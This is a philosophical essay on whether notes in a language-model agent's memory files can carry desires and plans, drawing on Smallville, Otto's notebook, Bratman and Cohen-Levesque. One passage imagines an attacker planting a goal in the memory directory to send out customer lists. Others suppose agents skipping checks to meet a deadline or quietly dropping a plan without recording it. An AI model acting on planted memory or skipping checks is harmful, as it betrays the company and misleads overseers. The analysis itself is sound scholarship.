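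*Generative Agents* (2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with its own memory. A user can command a character by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the character more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user told the pharmacist John Lin in this way that he was going to run against Sam in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. One sentence was enough to give him a goal, without any reason for it. Notes that reach an instance as the model's own earlier words may work in the same way.

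If notes work like this, their effect should depend on who has the authority to give orders. The sentence "ignore the old notes about records" should immediately stop the instance from taking care with records if a manager writes it, but should have little effect if it appears in a customer's email. The instance may also interpret its duty narrowly and protect the customer table without thinking about the invoices.

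A goal pursued out of obedience can still be real. Most employees pursue their employer's goals because it is their job, and many do so with ingenuity. But if the instances pursue a written goal out of obedience, the deepest goal they share is to comply, and they would share that without any notes.

### Acting in character

The instance may instead treat the note as evidence of what sort of agent it is, and then behave as that sort of agent would. Shanahan describes language models as role-playing human-like behaviour, and as playing a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. On this view, a note narrows the distribution. A careless engineer is unlikely to have written "I care about never losing a customer's record", so the note makes the model more likely to continue as a careful one.

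In Smallville, a self-description changed a character's choice without anyone giving an order. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, a student called Klaus Mueller chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though the two only ever passed each other. The designers then added a step called reflection, in which the model periodically generates general conclusions from a character's records. Entries about Klaus's reading and writing led to the conclusion that he was dedicated to his research. Another conclusion was that Maria worked hard at hers, and Klaus then chose her instead of Wolfgang.

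An instance that acts in character should generalise further than one that only follows instructions, since someone who cares about customers' records probably also tests her backups and double-checks invoices. But the character the model adopts depends on all the evidence it reads. If the rest of the directory shows a week of skipped checks and careless deletions, the model may continue as an agent that claims to care about records but doesn't, a type common in human writing.

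An actor can play Macbeth without wanting Duncan's crown, so acting in character may not involve any motive. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against a position they call illusionism, on which characters are projections in the user's mind and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They attribute it to Jonathan Birch, who points out that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation.

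The comparison with actors is less decisive than it looks. An actor has wants of his own, such as to be paid, that explain why he speaks his lines. It is harder to find anything a model wants apart from the role it plays. Also, an agent that plays a careful engineer with access to a real database will actually save the records.

### The stored sentence as a standing desire

Most of a person's desires are standing ones. You want your children to be safe even while you are thinking about your taxes, and the desire becomes occurrent, or active in your thinking, when something brings it to mind. A note in an agent's memory file may also be a standing desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the fullest argument that a stored sentence can be a desire. Their main example is Smallville, so the details of its characters' memory matter to the argument.

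Each character starts with a one-paragraph description, which the program splits into separate memories. The program then adds whatever the character observes to a list called the memory stream. To pick out the memories that bear on a situation, it gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{2} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{3} \cdot \text{relevance}.$$

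The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency falls by half a per cent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of the memory, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, weights them equally and puts the highest-scoring memories that fit into the prompt. A statement of desire that goes unretrieved for a game week has a recency of about 0.43 before rescaling, and a single retrieval restores it to 1.

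Reflection happens two or three times a day, whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. The model reads the latest hundred memories, proposes three questions about them, and writes conclusions that cite the memories supporting them. These conclusions are added to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

The model plans the character's day in five to eight chunks, then divides these into hours and finally into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. Plans also go into the stream, and a character can change them when something comes up.

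The designers gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. They set up nothing else for the party. Isabella invited friends and customers as she saw them, spent the previous afternoon decorating and got Maria to help. Maria invited Klaus, and five characters turned up.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such a character believes that P when its stream contains a sentence stating P, and desires that P when it contains a sentence of the form "You desire that P". The surrounding program gives these sentences the roles of beliefs and desires by determining how the model uses them in planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then check which of the main theories of belief and desire would support this proposal.

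Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker define belief and desire together. To desire that P is to be inclined to act in ways that would bring about P if one's beliefs were true, and to believe that P is to be inclined to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Isabella's invitations and decorations would tend to produce a party if the world were as her memories describe it, so on this theory she wants one. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett attribute a desire when it makes good sense of behaviour, and little would connect Isabella's many conversations without the goal of a party.

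Representationalists hold that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on its internal states. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, have causal powers and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Sentences in a memory stream have meaning, they affect what the character does, and an observer can predict its behaviour by reasoning from them, so on Fodor's view they can count as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents have a language of thought, which is English. David Lewis's functionalism gives the same result, because it identifies desires with whatever plays the role common sense assigns to them, and the designers built the memory stream to play that role.

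They acknowledge that on some theories of desire, Isabella may have no desires. If to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, an agent without consciousness has no desires. They reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. Psychofunctionalists define desire by its role in the scientific theory of human minds, and may exclude a system built so differently. On many other theories, Isabella does want her party. By the same reasoning, Monday's statement of value would be a desire of the system made up of the file, the scaffold and the model.

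The argument from Smallville to Monday's note is incomplete, however. Taken literally, the stored sentence "You desire that P" reports a fact about you, like a line in the childhood diary, whereas a desire that P is about P. A defender can reply that the words "You desire that" work as a label, like the name on a folder, and cause P to enter planning as a goal. That is roughly right for Smallville, where the program puts a summary of the character's goals and disposition into its prompts. But in a directory with three loose notes, no software sorts goals from facts, so the model has to do it.

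Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own condition for having mental states raises another difficulty. To avoid crediting characters in novels with desires, they propose that a system has mental states only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette fails this condition because the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's intentions for it. But Smallville's program prompts the model with a third-person question, "How would Eddy respond to John?", which is very close to the novelist's method. If the model has beliefs about what Eddy would do, Eddy seems to fail the condition too, as does an agent whose model works out what a careful engineer would do next. The natural reply is to deny that the model has a mind of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a bare model's desires are stable enough to make it an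 agent, but a model without stable desires could still have beliefs about Eddy.

### Otto's notebook

The idea that a written record can be part of a mind is older than language models. *The Extended Mind*, by Clark and Chalmers, compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. An opponent could object that, until he looked, Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this takes "one step too many", because the notebook is as constant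 for Otto as memory is for Inga, so mentioning it every time we explain his actions adds nothing.

They pick out four features of the case that make the entry count as a belief:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

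They are unsure whether the last is necessary.

Otto hears about an exhibition and decides to see it. Clark and Chalmers explain his walk to the museum by his own occurrent desire to go, together with the belief about the museum stored in his notebook. An agent's notes may have to supply both the desire and the belief. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler retells the story so that the notes also remind Otto that he is going to the museum, which makes her Otto more like Wednesday's instance.

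Clark and Chalmers mention desire only in passing. They suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store the diner's beliefs about his favourite meals, and add in brackets that this might even be seen as extended desire. The example is weak support for the idea that text can carry a motive, because the diner arrives with his own appetite and the waiter remembers only which meals he likes. A model that training has made generally conscientious may be in the diner's position, already motivated to do its work well and using a note only to learn what the work is.

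The endorsement condition is also harder to meet for a desire than for a belief. Endorsing an address means accepting it as true. An instance could accept "I care about never losing a customer's record" as true, as the woman accepts her diary, and still throw away damaged records. Endorsing a desire would have to mean being motivated by the sentence, and whether text can motivate its reader is the question at issue.

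*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) applies the conditions to agents and assigns them to two parts of the system. A fast memory store can make information constantly available, but only the loop that calls the model can ensure that the agent consults and acts on it. In one of the paper's tasks, agents saved up to 17 items in a store that responded in about a tenth of a millisecond, but they read it only once per run, saw at most eight items, and missed facts it contained. When ordinary code checked the store before every action, the agent could not neglect it. So a statement of value is more plausibly a standing desire if it is in a file that loads every session than if it is in an archive.

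The four conditions may be too permissive. Gertler imagines Elsa, who mistakes a demon for a virtuous being and willingly gives it control of her thoughts. The demon never sleeps, she can't help accepting what it makes her think, and she agreed to the arrangement. All four conditions seem to hold, yet the demon is surely outside her mind. Similarly, an attacker who wrote "I care about sending customer lists to this address" into the memory directory could satisfy the first three conditions, so only the fourth, which Clark and Chalmers doubt, would stop that sentence from counting as the agent's own.

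In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers considers another objection, which he thinks is the strongest. It holds that the mind lies between perception and action, so anything Otto must look at is outside it. Chalmers would rather give up that boundary, because the belief in Otto's notebook explains Otto's behaviour much as an ordinary belief would. The boundary is hard to draw for a language-model agent. An instance that calls a tool to read a sentence from a file resembles Otto with his notebook. But a scaffold can put the same sentence into the context before the instance produces its first word, and then the instance never looks it up.

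### Whether the weights do all the motivating

A note stored in a file has no desires, and it has no effect unless someone runs a model on it. Even then, a different model might read the note and carry on as before. These observations suggest, but don't prove, that the motivation comes entirely from the model's weights.

A stored state motivates nothing until a system uses it, whether the state is in a note or a brain. Whatever in a sleeping woman's brain amounts to her wish to finish her thesis does nothing until the rest of the brain draws on it. If a note cannot carry a motive because it needs a reader, then by the same reasoning her wish cannot be a motive while she sleeps, and people would want nothing in their sleep.

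Gertler points out that the notebook moves Otto only by giving him an occurrent belief. If a twin's notebook listed the wrong street but he misread it as the right one, he would still walk to the right street. Standing beliefs in the brain also seem to act only through occurrent ones, so she concludes that only occurrent states are strictly mental. On her view, a note could cause a motive but never be one, and the same would be true of anything a person's brain stores overnight. This gives no reason to consider the brain's storage a better candidate for a motive than a file.

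A narrower version of the objection still holds. Some models might adopt whatever goal they find in their notes, whether it is to protect the records, delete them or finish by Friday. The only settled desire of such a model would be to follow its notes, which is the obedience account again. We would see a person as suggestible rather than ambitious if her ambitions changed with whatever was written on a card in her pocket. Other models might protect the records whatever they read, in which case the note would have no effect on their goal. Whether a note can carry a motive therefore depends on how much the note determines the goal and how much the model reading it does.

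### Interpretation and quasi-desires

An interpretationist attributes a desire on the basis of a stable pattern of behaviour, and doesn't need to locate it in the file or in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good evidence that language models represent the world internally. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then work out the contents of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But nearly every theory of desire also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. The crucial question for them is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

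Notes might give a model's aims some of the stability they lack. A model whose aims change from one conversation to the next could pursue a single aim for weeks if every run began with the same sentence. An interpretationist would then have reason to attribute a desire to the model and the file together, even if the model alone had no such desire.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-desire", which leaves open whether a system has real desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define desire itself in exactly this way, while Chalmers is only defining a new word. Congdon's example is that Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. Chalmers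 attributes quasi-desires to virtual entities bound to threads of conversation memory, rather than to the model in the abstract.

The concept of a quasi-desire is enough for a company that wants to know whether its agent will protect the records. It is less helpful for explaining where the agent's care comes from, because a careful model with an empty memory directory quasi-desires to protect the records just as much as a model that cares only because of the note.

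### Two notes and two readers

An experimenter could separate the note's contribution from the model's by testing two notes with two models. One note is "I care about never losing a customer's record" and the other is "I care about finishing on time". The experimenter runs models A and B with each note, using the same standing prompt, the same half-finished database and no other mention of either goal. Each instance then comes across a damaged record. It can repair the record and miss the deadline, or drop the record and finish on time. The table gives invented counts of repairs in 100 runs of each combination.

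| What deserves the credit | A, records note | A, deadline note | B, records note | B, deadline note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| The reader | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| The pair | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For each model, let Δ be the number of repairs with the records note minus the number with the deadline note. If the note deserves the credit, Δ is 70 for both models, and it makes no difference which model reads it. If the reader does, Δ is 0 for both, and A makes 70 more repairs than B whichever note it reads. If the pair does, Δ is 70 for A and 0 for B, so frequent repairs require both the records note and a model that takes it up. The quantity

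$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

is 70 in that case and 0 in the other two. Statisticians call it an interaction.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If the table's cells, read across each row, were 90, 60, 50 and 20 repairs, the records note would add 30 repairs for either model, model A would add 40 with either note, and the interaction would be 0. The note and the model would then contribute independently to the number of repairs.

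The credit also depends on which readers the experimenter picks. Suppose both models respond to notes, so the experimenter credits the note. If the experimenter then replaces B with a model that ignores its memory directory, the credit goes to the pair, although the note and model A haven't changed. The weights objection is right that a note always needs a suitable reader, but with such a reader the note can still determine which goal the agent pursues.

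The experimenter would need other variations to learn how the note works. A manager's message to disregard old notes should stop an instance that follows the note out of obedience, while a directory full of evidence of carelessness should weaken the note's effect on an instance that is acting in character. The standing-desire account is harder to test because it concerns what counts as a desire rather than how the model processes the sentence. A note that an instance follows out of obedience might still be a standing desire on several theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey.

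A purely factual note could produce the same table. An instance that reads "the company pays a fine for every lost record" will probably repair more records, even if it cares only about the company's money. The experimenter can check by adding that the regulator has abolished the fine. An instance that was protecting the money should now drop the damaged record and meet the deadline, while one that cares about the records should keep repairing them.

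## How a later instance can reinterpret an inherited plan

The second of Monday's notes, "finish the move by Friday, use method B", is a plan. It contains a decision about what to do, which the statement of value about customers' records left open. Wednesday's instance inherits that decision and has to work out what it means without having taken part in making it.

### What plans do for planners

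In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of deciding when the time comes to act. They often have too little time to deliberate then, and they need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times.

His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan settles whether to fly, but he still has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Together with his other plans, it rules out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, he will at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

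Plans can only do all this if they are fairly stable. If he reopened the question every hour, the plan would save him no thought and his wife could not arrange to meet the plane. So the default is not to reconsider unless new information gives a reason to. Someone who learns that a plan is impossible has to think again, but learning of another reason in its favour doesn't require this. Many cases are less clear. A theatregoer might find that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Whether he thinks again usually depends on habit, because nobody can stop each time to work out whether a plan needs rethinking.

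Habit sometimes keeps a person to a plan that he would have dropped on reflection. Bratman thinks this can be reasonable, because reconsidering takes time and effort. Suppose method C would save Wednesday's instance fifteen minutes, but it would take an hour to check whether C fits everything the company has already arranged around B. The instance does better to stay with B without checking, though it should check if C would save two days.

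### What a file keeps of a plan

An instance that inherits a written plan still has to decide how to carry it out. If it reads "finish the move by Friday" and finds the invoices still in the old database, it has to work out how to copy them. The plan can also still rule options out, if the instance reads it early enough. When a colleague asks to lock the old table for the afternoon, the instance can refuse because the planned copying method needs to read from that table. But if a plan to rename the tables sits in another file that nobody opens, the instance may adopt a plan that conflicts with it.

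When the time to act comes, the running instance has to recognize that the plan now applies. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that intentions in general can last a long time and lie dormant, and that an intention's existence does not determine when to act on it.

The hardest role to preserve is resistance to reconsideration. Bratman treats this as a defining feature of intention, and it is a disposition of the planner. Text has no dispositions, so the later instance must get this one from its training or from a standing prompt with a line such as "follow the plan file unless something blocks you". The later instance may also be unable to tell what else a change of plan would affect. On Monday the company may have announced a shutdown for Thursday night and reserved a server, assuming it would use method B. If the note mentions neither, the instance may switch to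 C without knowing that those arrangements depend on B.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed an architecture in which an agent's plans filter out incompatible options by default, though some options can override the filter. Four years later, Bratman conjectured that a designed planner might suit stricter rules for keeping to plans than a reflective person could accept. A person who keeps to plans because doing so usually works out better will sometimes see plainly that this time it won't. Carrying on regardless would be what J. J. C. Smart, objecting to a similar feature of rule utilitarianism, called "rule-worship". A designer doesn't face this problem, because she can choose the rule with the best long-run results and build it in.

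Language-model agents fall partly on both sides of this contrast. An engineer can write "never depart from the plan file" into the standing prompt, but a capable model can also work out what the rule is for and notice when following it would defeat that purpose. The model is then in much the same position as the reflective person.

In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) goes to the other extreme and requires a system to reconsider every planned message before sending it. In his example, a user mentions an interview, the assistant schedules a good-luck message for the next morning, and the user then says the interview is off. A simple timer would send the message anyway. Constant reconsideration makes sense here because rethinking a greeting takes little effort and nothing else depends on it. The database move is more like the flight home, because other people's arrangements depend on it.

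### When to give a goal up

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), built a formal theory of intention around the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, state its central definition, the persistent goal, in this form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\mathrm{PGOAL}\ x\ p\ q) \equiv\ & (\mathrm{BEL}\ x\ \neg p) \wedge (\mathrm{GOAL}\ x\ \Diamond p)\ \wedge \\
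& (\mathrm{UNTIL}\ [(\mathrm{BEL}\ x\ p) \vee (\mathrm{BEL}\ x\ \Box\neg p) \vee (\mathrm{BEL}\ x\ \neg q)]\ \ (\mathrm{GOAL}\ x\ \Diamond p))
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, agent x has p as a persistent goal, relative to a reason q, if

- x believes that p is not yet true,
- x wants p to be true at some point (◇p), and
- x goes on wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true (□¬p), or that q is false.

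Without q, only success or impossibility can end the commitment, and Levesque and colleagues call such an agent fanatically committed. They mostly use q for subgoals, where q, the reason for the subgoal, is that the agent has some higher goal. An agent that gives up the higher goal is then free to drop the subgoal.

Suppose Monday's instance chose a Friday deadline because the licence for the old database ran out on Saturday, and on Wednesday the company renews the licence for a year. If Monday's instance were still running, it would see that the deadline no longer mattered. Wednesday's instance may also learn of the renewal and so believe that q is false, which should release it from the deadline. But it doesn't know that q was the reason for the deadline, so it keeps working towards Friday and may skip checks to finish in time. If a note omits the reason for a goal, the instance that reads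 it must either stay fanatically committed or guess at q.

Later instances often guess correctly what a note leaves out. If a note sets the goal of moving the company's records by Friday and the move is unfinished on Saturday, that goal has ended under the definition, because it can no longer be met. The note contains no instruction to finish late, but any sensible instance would continue anyway, because it would assume that the company wants its records moved.

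The definition also allows endless delay. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) discuss an objection by Singh, who showed that on the original theory a committed agent's goal can come about without the agent doing anything. Their repair includes the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. A lineage might easily violate that assumption, because each instance could copy "finish the move" into the next summary, sincerely want it done, and leave the work to its successor.

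An instance that drops a goal should also record that it has done so. If Wednesday's instance abandons method B but leaves the plan file unchanged, Thursday's instance will probably take B up again. Levesque and colleagues describe a similar problem with two drivers in convoy, one leading until the other knows the way home. If each driver has only a private intention and the leader realises that he doesn't know the way either, nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving the other puzzled. So in their account of joint commitment, a member who finds that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new goal of letting the others know.

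### Five readings of one line

The wording of a note does not determine its purpose. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of someone who yells "What are you doing?" at a person pounding nails into an expensive coffee table. The question also conveys that the speaker wants the person to stop. "Use method B" is grammatically a command, but so are the steps of a recipe and a friend's tip about a restaurant, so a later instance could read it as an order, a step in a procedure, or advice. Each reading supplies a different q in the definition.

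| Reading | Reason the reader supplies (q) | What the instance does if method C proves faster |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order | Someone in authority still wants this | Keeps to B, or asks permission to change |
| Advice | B is still the best method | Switches to C |
| Record of a past decision | The grounds for the decision still hold | Keeps to B unless those grounds have changed |
| End in itself | None | Keeps to B, even if the move suffers |
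| Obsolete remark | Something the reader already thinks false | Ignores the note and plans afresh |

An instance will tend to read a note as an order if the note says "must" or names a manager, if the standing prompt describes the memory files as instructions, or if the scaffold delivers the notes in a message from the user, as *RECAP* does. A model with a strong trained tendency to comply may do so without any of these cues. "B worked well on the test tables" sounds like advice, as does almost anything in a file that the standing prompt introduces as potentially helpful background. A model that relies on its own judgement will also tend to read notes as advice.

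The date, past tense and rejected alternative in "Monday: chose B over A, because A fails on duplicate rows" suggest that the note is a record. An instance that takes the decision as its own, as the presentation in *FOCUS* encourages, has some reason to treat the question as settled. But if it attributes the decision to a predecessor, the note is evidence that B had merits on Monday.

The instance will treat method B as an end in itself if the note leaves out the method's purpose and the instance reads the note literally. Capital letters and the word "always" make this more likely but aren't necessary. Experimenters have studied agents in which an instrumental goal displaces the main one.

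A note looks obsolete if it is old, if it conflicts with what the instance can see, or if the standing prompt warns that notes go stale, but it may still be correct. Course slides from UT Austin describe a build script that had to use a relative path because, on some Windows machines, Python could not use the form an absolute path took. The script looks odd, and tidying it in the obvious way brings the bug back, so the course keeps a dated entry explaining why.

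One instance can also read the two halves of the line differently. Monday's instance probably meant the deadline as a requirement and the method as a suggestion, but it joined them with a comma, so a reader could easily take both as requirements or both as suggestions.

### How summaries turn a means into an end

Suppose that Monday's note was originally longer, and that successive instances summarised it as follows. The example is invented.

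- Monday: "Finish the move by Friday, because the old licence expires on Saturday. Use method B for now, since A fails on duplicate rows. Go back to A once the duplicates are gone, because A checks every record."
- Tuesday: "Finish the move by Friday. Use method B until the duplicates are gone."
- Wednesday: "Finish the move by Friday, use method B."
- Thursday: "Use method B for the database."
- A month later: "Always use method B for databases."

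Each of the first four versions is a fair summary of the one before. Tuesday's drops the reasons, which everyone knew at the time. Wednesday's drops the condition, perhaps because an instance had just removed the duplicates and the words about them no longer seemed relevant. Under that condition, the lineage should have gone back to method A at that point. Only the last version adds anything, and by then the lineage is avoiding the method that checks every record.

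Let b be "the instance uses method B" and m "the move is finished". The lineage began with

$$(\mathrm{PGOAL}\ x\ b\ (\mathrm{GOAL}\ x\ m))$$

and ended with

$$(\mathrm{PGOAL}\ x\ b).$$

The agent now treats method B, originally a means, as an end, though no instance decided that it mattered for its own sake. Salle and colleagues counted missing rules rather than missing reasons, so their figures don't show how often this happens. But "use B until the duplicates are gone" is an instruction about how to work, and the summaries in their coding sessions often omitted such instructions.

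The slides from UT Austin recommend keeping temporary hand-offs apart from lasting rules. A hand-off holds the current status and the next step, and someone deletes it when the task is done. If a rule exists only because the code needs a workaround, whoever removes the workaround should remove the rule in the same change, so that later sessions don't follow a rule that no longer has a purpose.

The same slides put the reasons for decisions in a history file that agents have to search. An instance may never search it, just as it may never look up a statement of value in an archive. It then cannot use the third way of dropping a persistent goal, which is to recognise that the reason for it no longer holds. Writing "By Friday (licence expires Saturday)" avoids the problem with three extra words.

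A recorded reason can also make a later instance too willing to change the plan. Monday's instance may have had three reasons for choosing Friday but written down only the licence. If the company then renews the licence, the later instance thinks it is free to delay, although a team of engineers has given up its Friday evening to help.

### Whether an earlier decision binds a later reader

An instance may understand an inherited plan perfectly and still ask why it should follow it. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention to an interim report on what a person judges desirable given what they now know. If the person's view turns out to be wrong, they generally have no reason to act as they intended. On this view, a later instance should give an inherited plan only as much weight as the beliefs behind it.

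Bratman replies that this overlooks the pressures towards stability. He holds that intentions give "framework reasons", which shape the options a person considers. These reasons have force because planning as a whole helps satisfy the person's rational desires, and planners who respect their plans do better. So even on his view, the earlier self has no special authority over the later one.

Bratman tests the limits of this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, which will make you ill but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before you would have to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should be resolute, form the intention and then drink, because people with that policy get rich. Bratman thinks that by the afternoon you plainly have no reason to drink, and that a rational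 person would not. A lineage could face a milder version. Suppose the company grants access to the old database because the plan file promises a full check afterwards. Thursday's instance already has access, so it doesn't need to do the check to get it. But unlike the person in Kavka's puzzle, it still has a reason to follow through, because the company reads the files and will trust the next plan less if it doesn't.

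Deciding to do something also cannot make it the right thing to do. If it could, anyone could justify a foolish act by first deciding to do it. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, concludes that intentions are not reasons, but that an agent must still carry out an intention unless it deliberately repudiates it. By that standard, an instance may drop method B by writing "B cancelled, C is better", but not by quietly forgetting it. This assumes that the intention belongs to the instance.

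Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), rejects the idea that one's own past has a special claim. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics from breakfast to tea without learning anything new, with a conference where a dozen physicists hold a dozen views. Frank seems irrational and the physicists don't, so it is tempting to conclude that people must agree with their past selves in a way that they needn't agree with strangers. Hedden thinks that the difference lies in the evidence. The physicists may have different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day. He defends two principles:

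- Synchronicity: what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

That paper deals only with belief. His book *Reasons Without Persons* argues more broadly that a theory of rationality needs no norms that hold across time. MIT EECS's *Using reason, again and again* reports that he thinks of past selves as something like teammates. On this view, Wednesday's instance would give Monday's decision the same weight as one made by any equally competent and well-informed colleague.

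This view suits a lineage in one respect. Hedden imagines a teletransporter like Parfit's that makes two duplicates of the traveller instead of one. He argues that we can say what each duplicate ought to believe, given its evidence, without first settling which, if either, is the traveller. If the same is true of plans, Wednesday's instance can decide about method B without knowing whether it is the same agent that chose the method.

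The two sides would usually give the same advice, because the half-written script, the reserved server and the announced shutdown are all facts on Wednesday that a time-slice theorist can take into account. They differ when the earlier decision has left nothing behind except the note. Suppose B and C are equally good and nobody has started work. Bratman's planner stays with B, since nothing relevant has changed. A time-slice theorist finds no reason in the note as such to keep B, so this instance may choose C, and the next may choose B again.

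The time-slice theorist can reasonably reply that each instance can foresee the waste and so has a reason now to follow whatever plan is in the file, much as drivers who are strangers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road. This keeps the lineage stable without giving Monday's instance any authority.

Others think this leaves something out. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm across time, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The database plan is partial, since it has no instructions for the invoices. Replying to another critic in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that extended processes such as reasoning might have their own requirements, so long as these derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

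### The Russian and his document

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to give it. "If I lose these ideals," he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

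The husband does lose his ideals, and in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. She might refuse because she made her promise to the young man she married, and regards her cynical husband as only his later self. Parfit contrasts this with a friend who promises never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgement, whereas the husband's judgement is clear. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, so the wife can refuse only if, in some sense, he is not the person she promised.

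The young man's intention does very little to bind the older man in this story. Parfit finds it plausible that someone who says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" binds only the present self. The older man cannot get the land back because of a legal document and a wife who will not sign. If the young man had only written "give the land to the peasants" in a notebook, the older man could have crossed it out.

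A plan in a file that any instance can edit is like the notebook. To make the plan more like the document, Monday's instance would need to put it where later instances can't change it, such as in a standing prompt that only a manager can edit. The manager would then have the wife's role. But the Russian is giving away his own land for his own ideals, while the agent is moving the company's records because the company asked it to. The company can therefore cancel its request on Tuesday without betraying anyone.

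Parfit also suggests that the weaker the psychological connections between two selves, the more plausible it is that the later one starts with a clean slate. The notes carry few such connections, so Monday's decision only weakly binds Wednesday's instance as its own commitment. But Parfit adds that it may make sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments. If so, an instance could inherit Monday's commitments without having made them, as an heir takes on a family debt.

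### Rereading an old diary

People also find plans they don't remember making. Suppose a woman opens a diary from ten years ago and reads, "finish the book by June, write in the mornings only". She must decide whether the plan still matters to her, and she may care about it only slightly, and only because her younger self did. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust in which the narrator's new self has heard so much about Albertine from the old one that it finds her attractive too, though this is "merely an affection at second hand". An instance that protects the deadline because the file mentions one is in a similar position.

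The comparison fails partly because the diary never kept her plan going. In the months after she wrote that line, she went to her desk because she intended to, and she would have done so even if she had lost the diary. If someone deletes the agent's plan file, the plan survives only in the half-finished work and in whatever the user repeats.

She also remembers things that the diary doesn't record. The line may remind her that she wrote the rule about mornings when she worked evenings and had only mornings free, so she knows it no longer applies. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) says he remembers that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he remembers neither the event nor learning about it. He argues that people can retain facts about the past as evidence and reason from them directly, without always having to infer them from how things now seem. She can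 check the diary against facts she has retained in this way, and may say, "I never really meant that." Wednesday's instance can check a note only against text and files, so it is much harder for it to catch a misleading one.

The instance does have an advantage over her, because it runs on the same weights as its predecessor, whereas she has changed over ten years. Shown the same tables, it would probably choose method B for much the same reasons, so it can often reconstruct a reason that the note left out. But it can't reconstruct the reason for the deadline this way, because the licence isn't in the tables. It may suppose instead that the staff wanted a free weekend, and when it learns that they will be working on Saturday anyway, it may drop the deadline a day before the licence expires.

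## How a growing memory could change what later instances pursue

As instances add what they have learned to memory, later instances could come to pursue something different from what the first one pursued, even if every earlier note is kept. This differs from misreading a plan, which usually happens because the note leaves something out.

### New beliefs under fixed values

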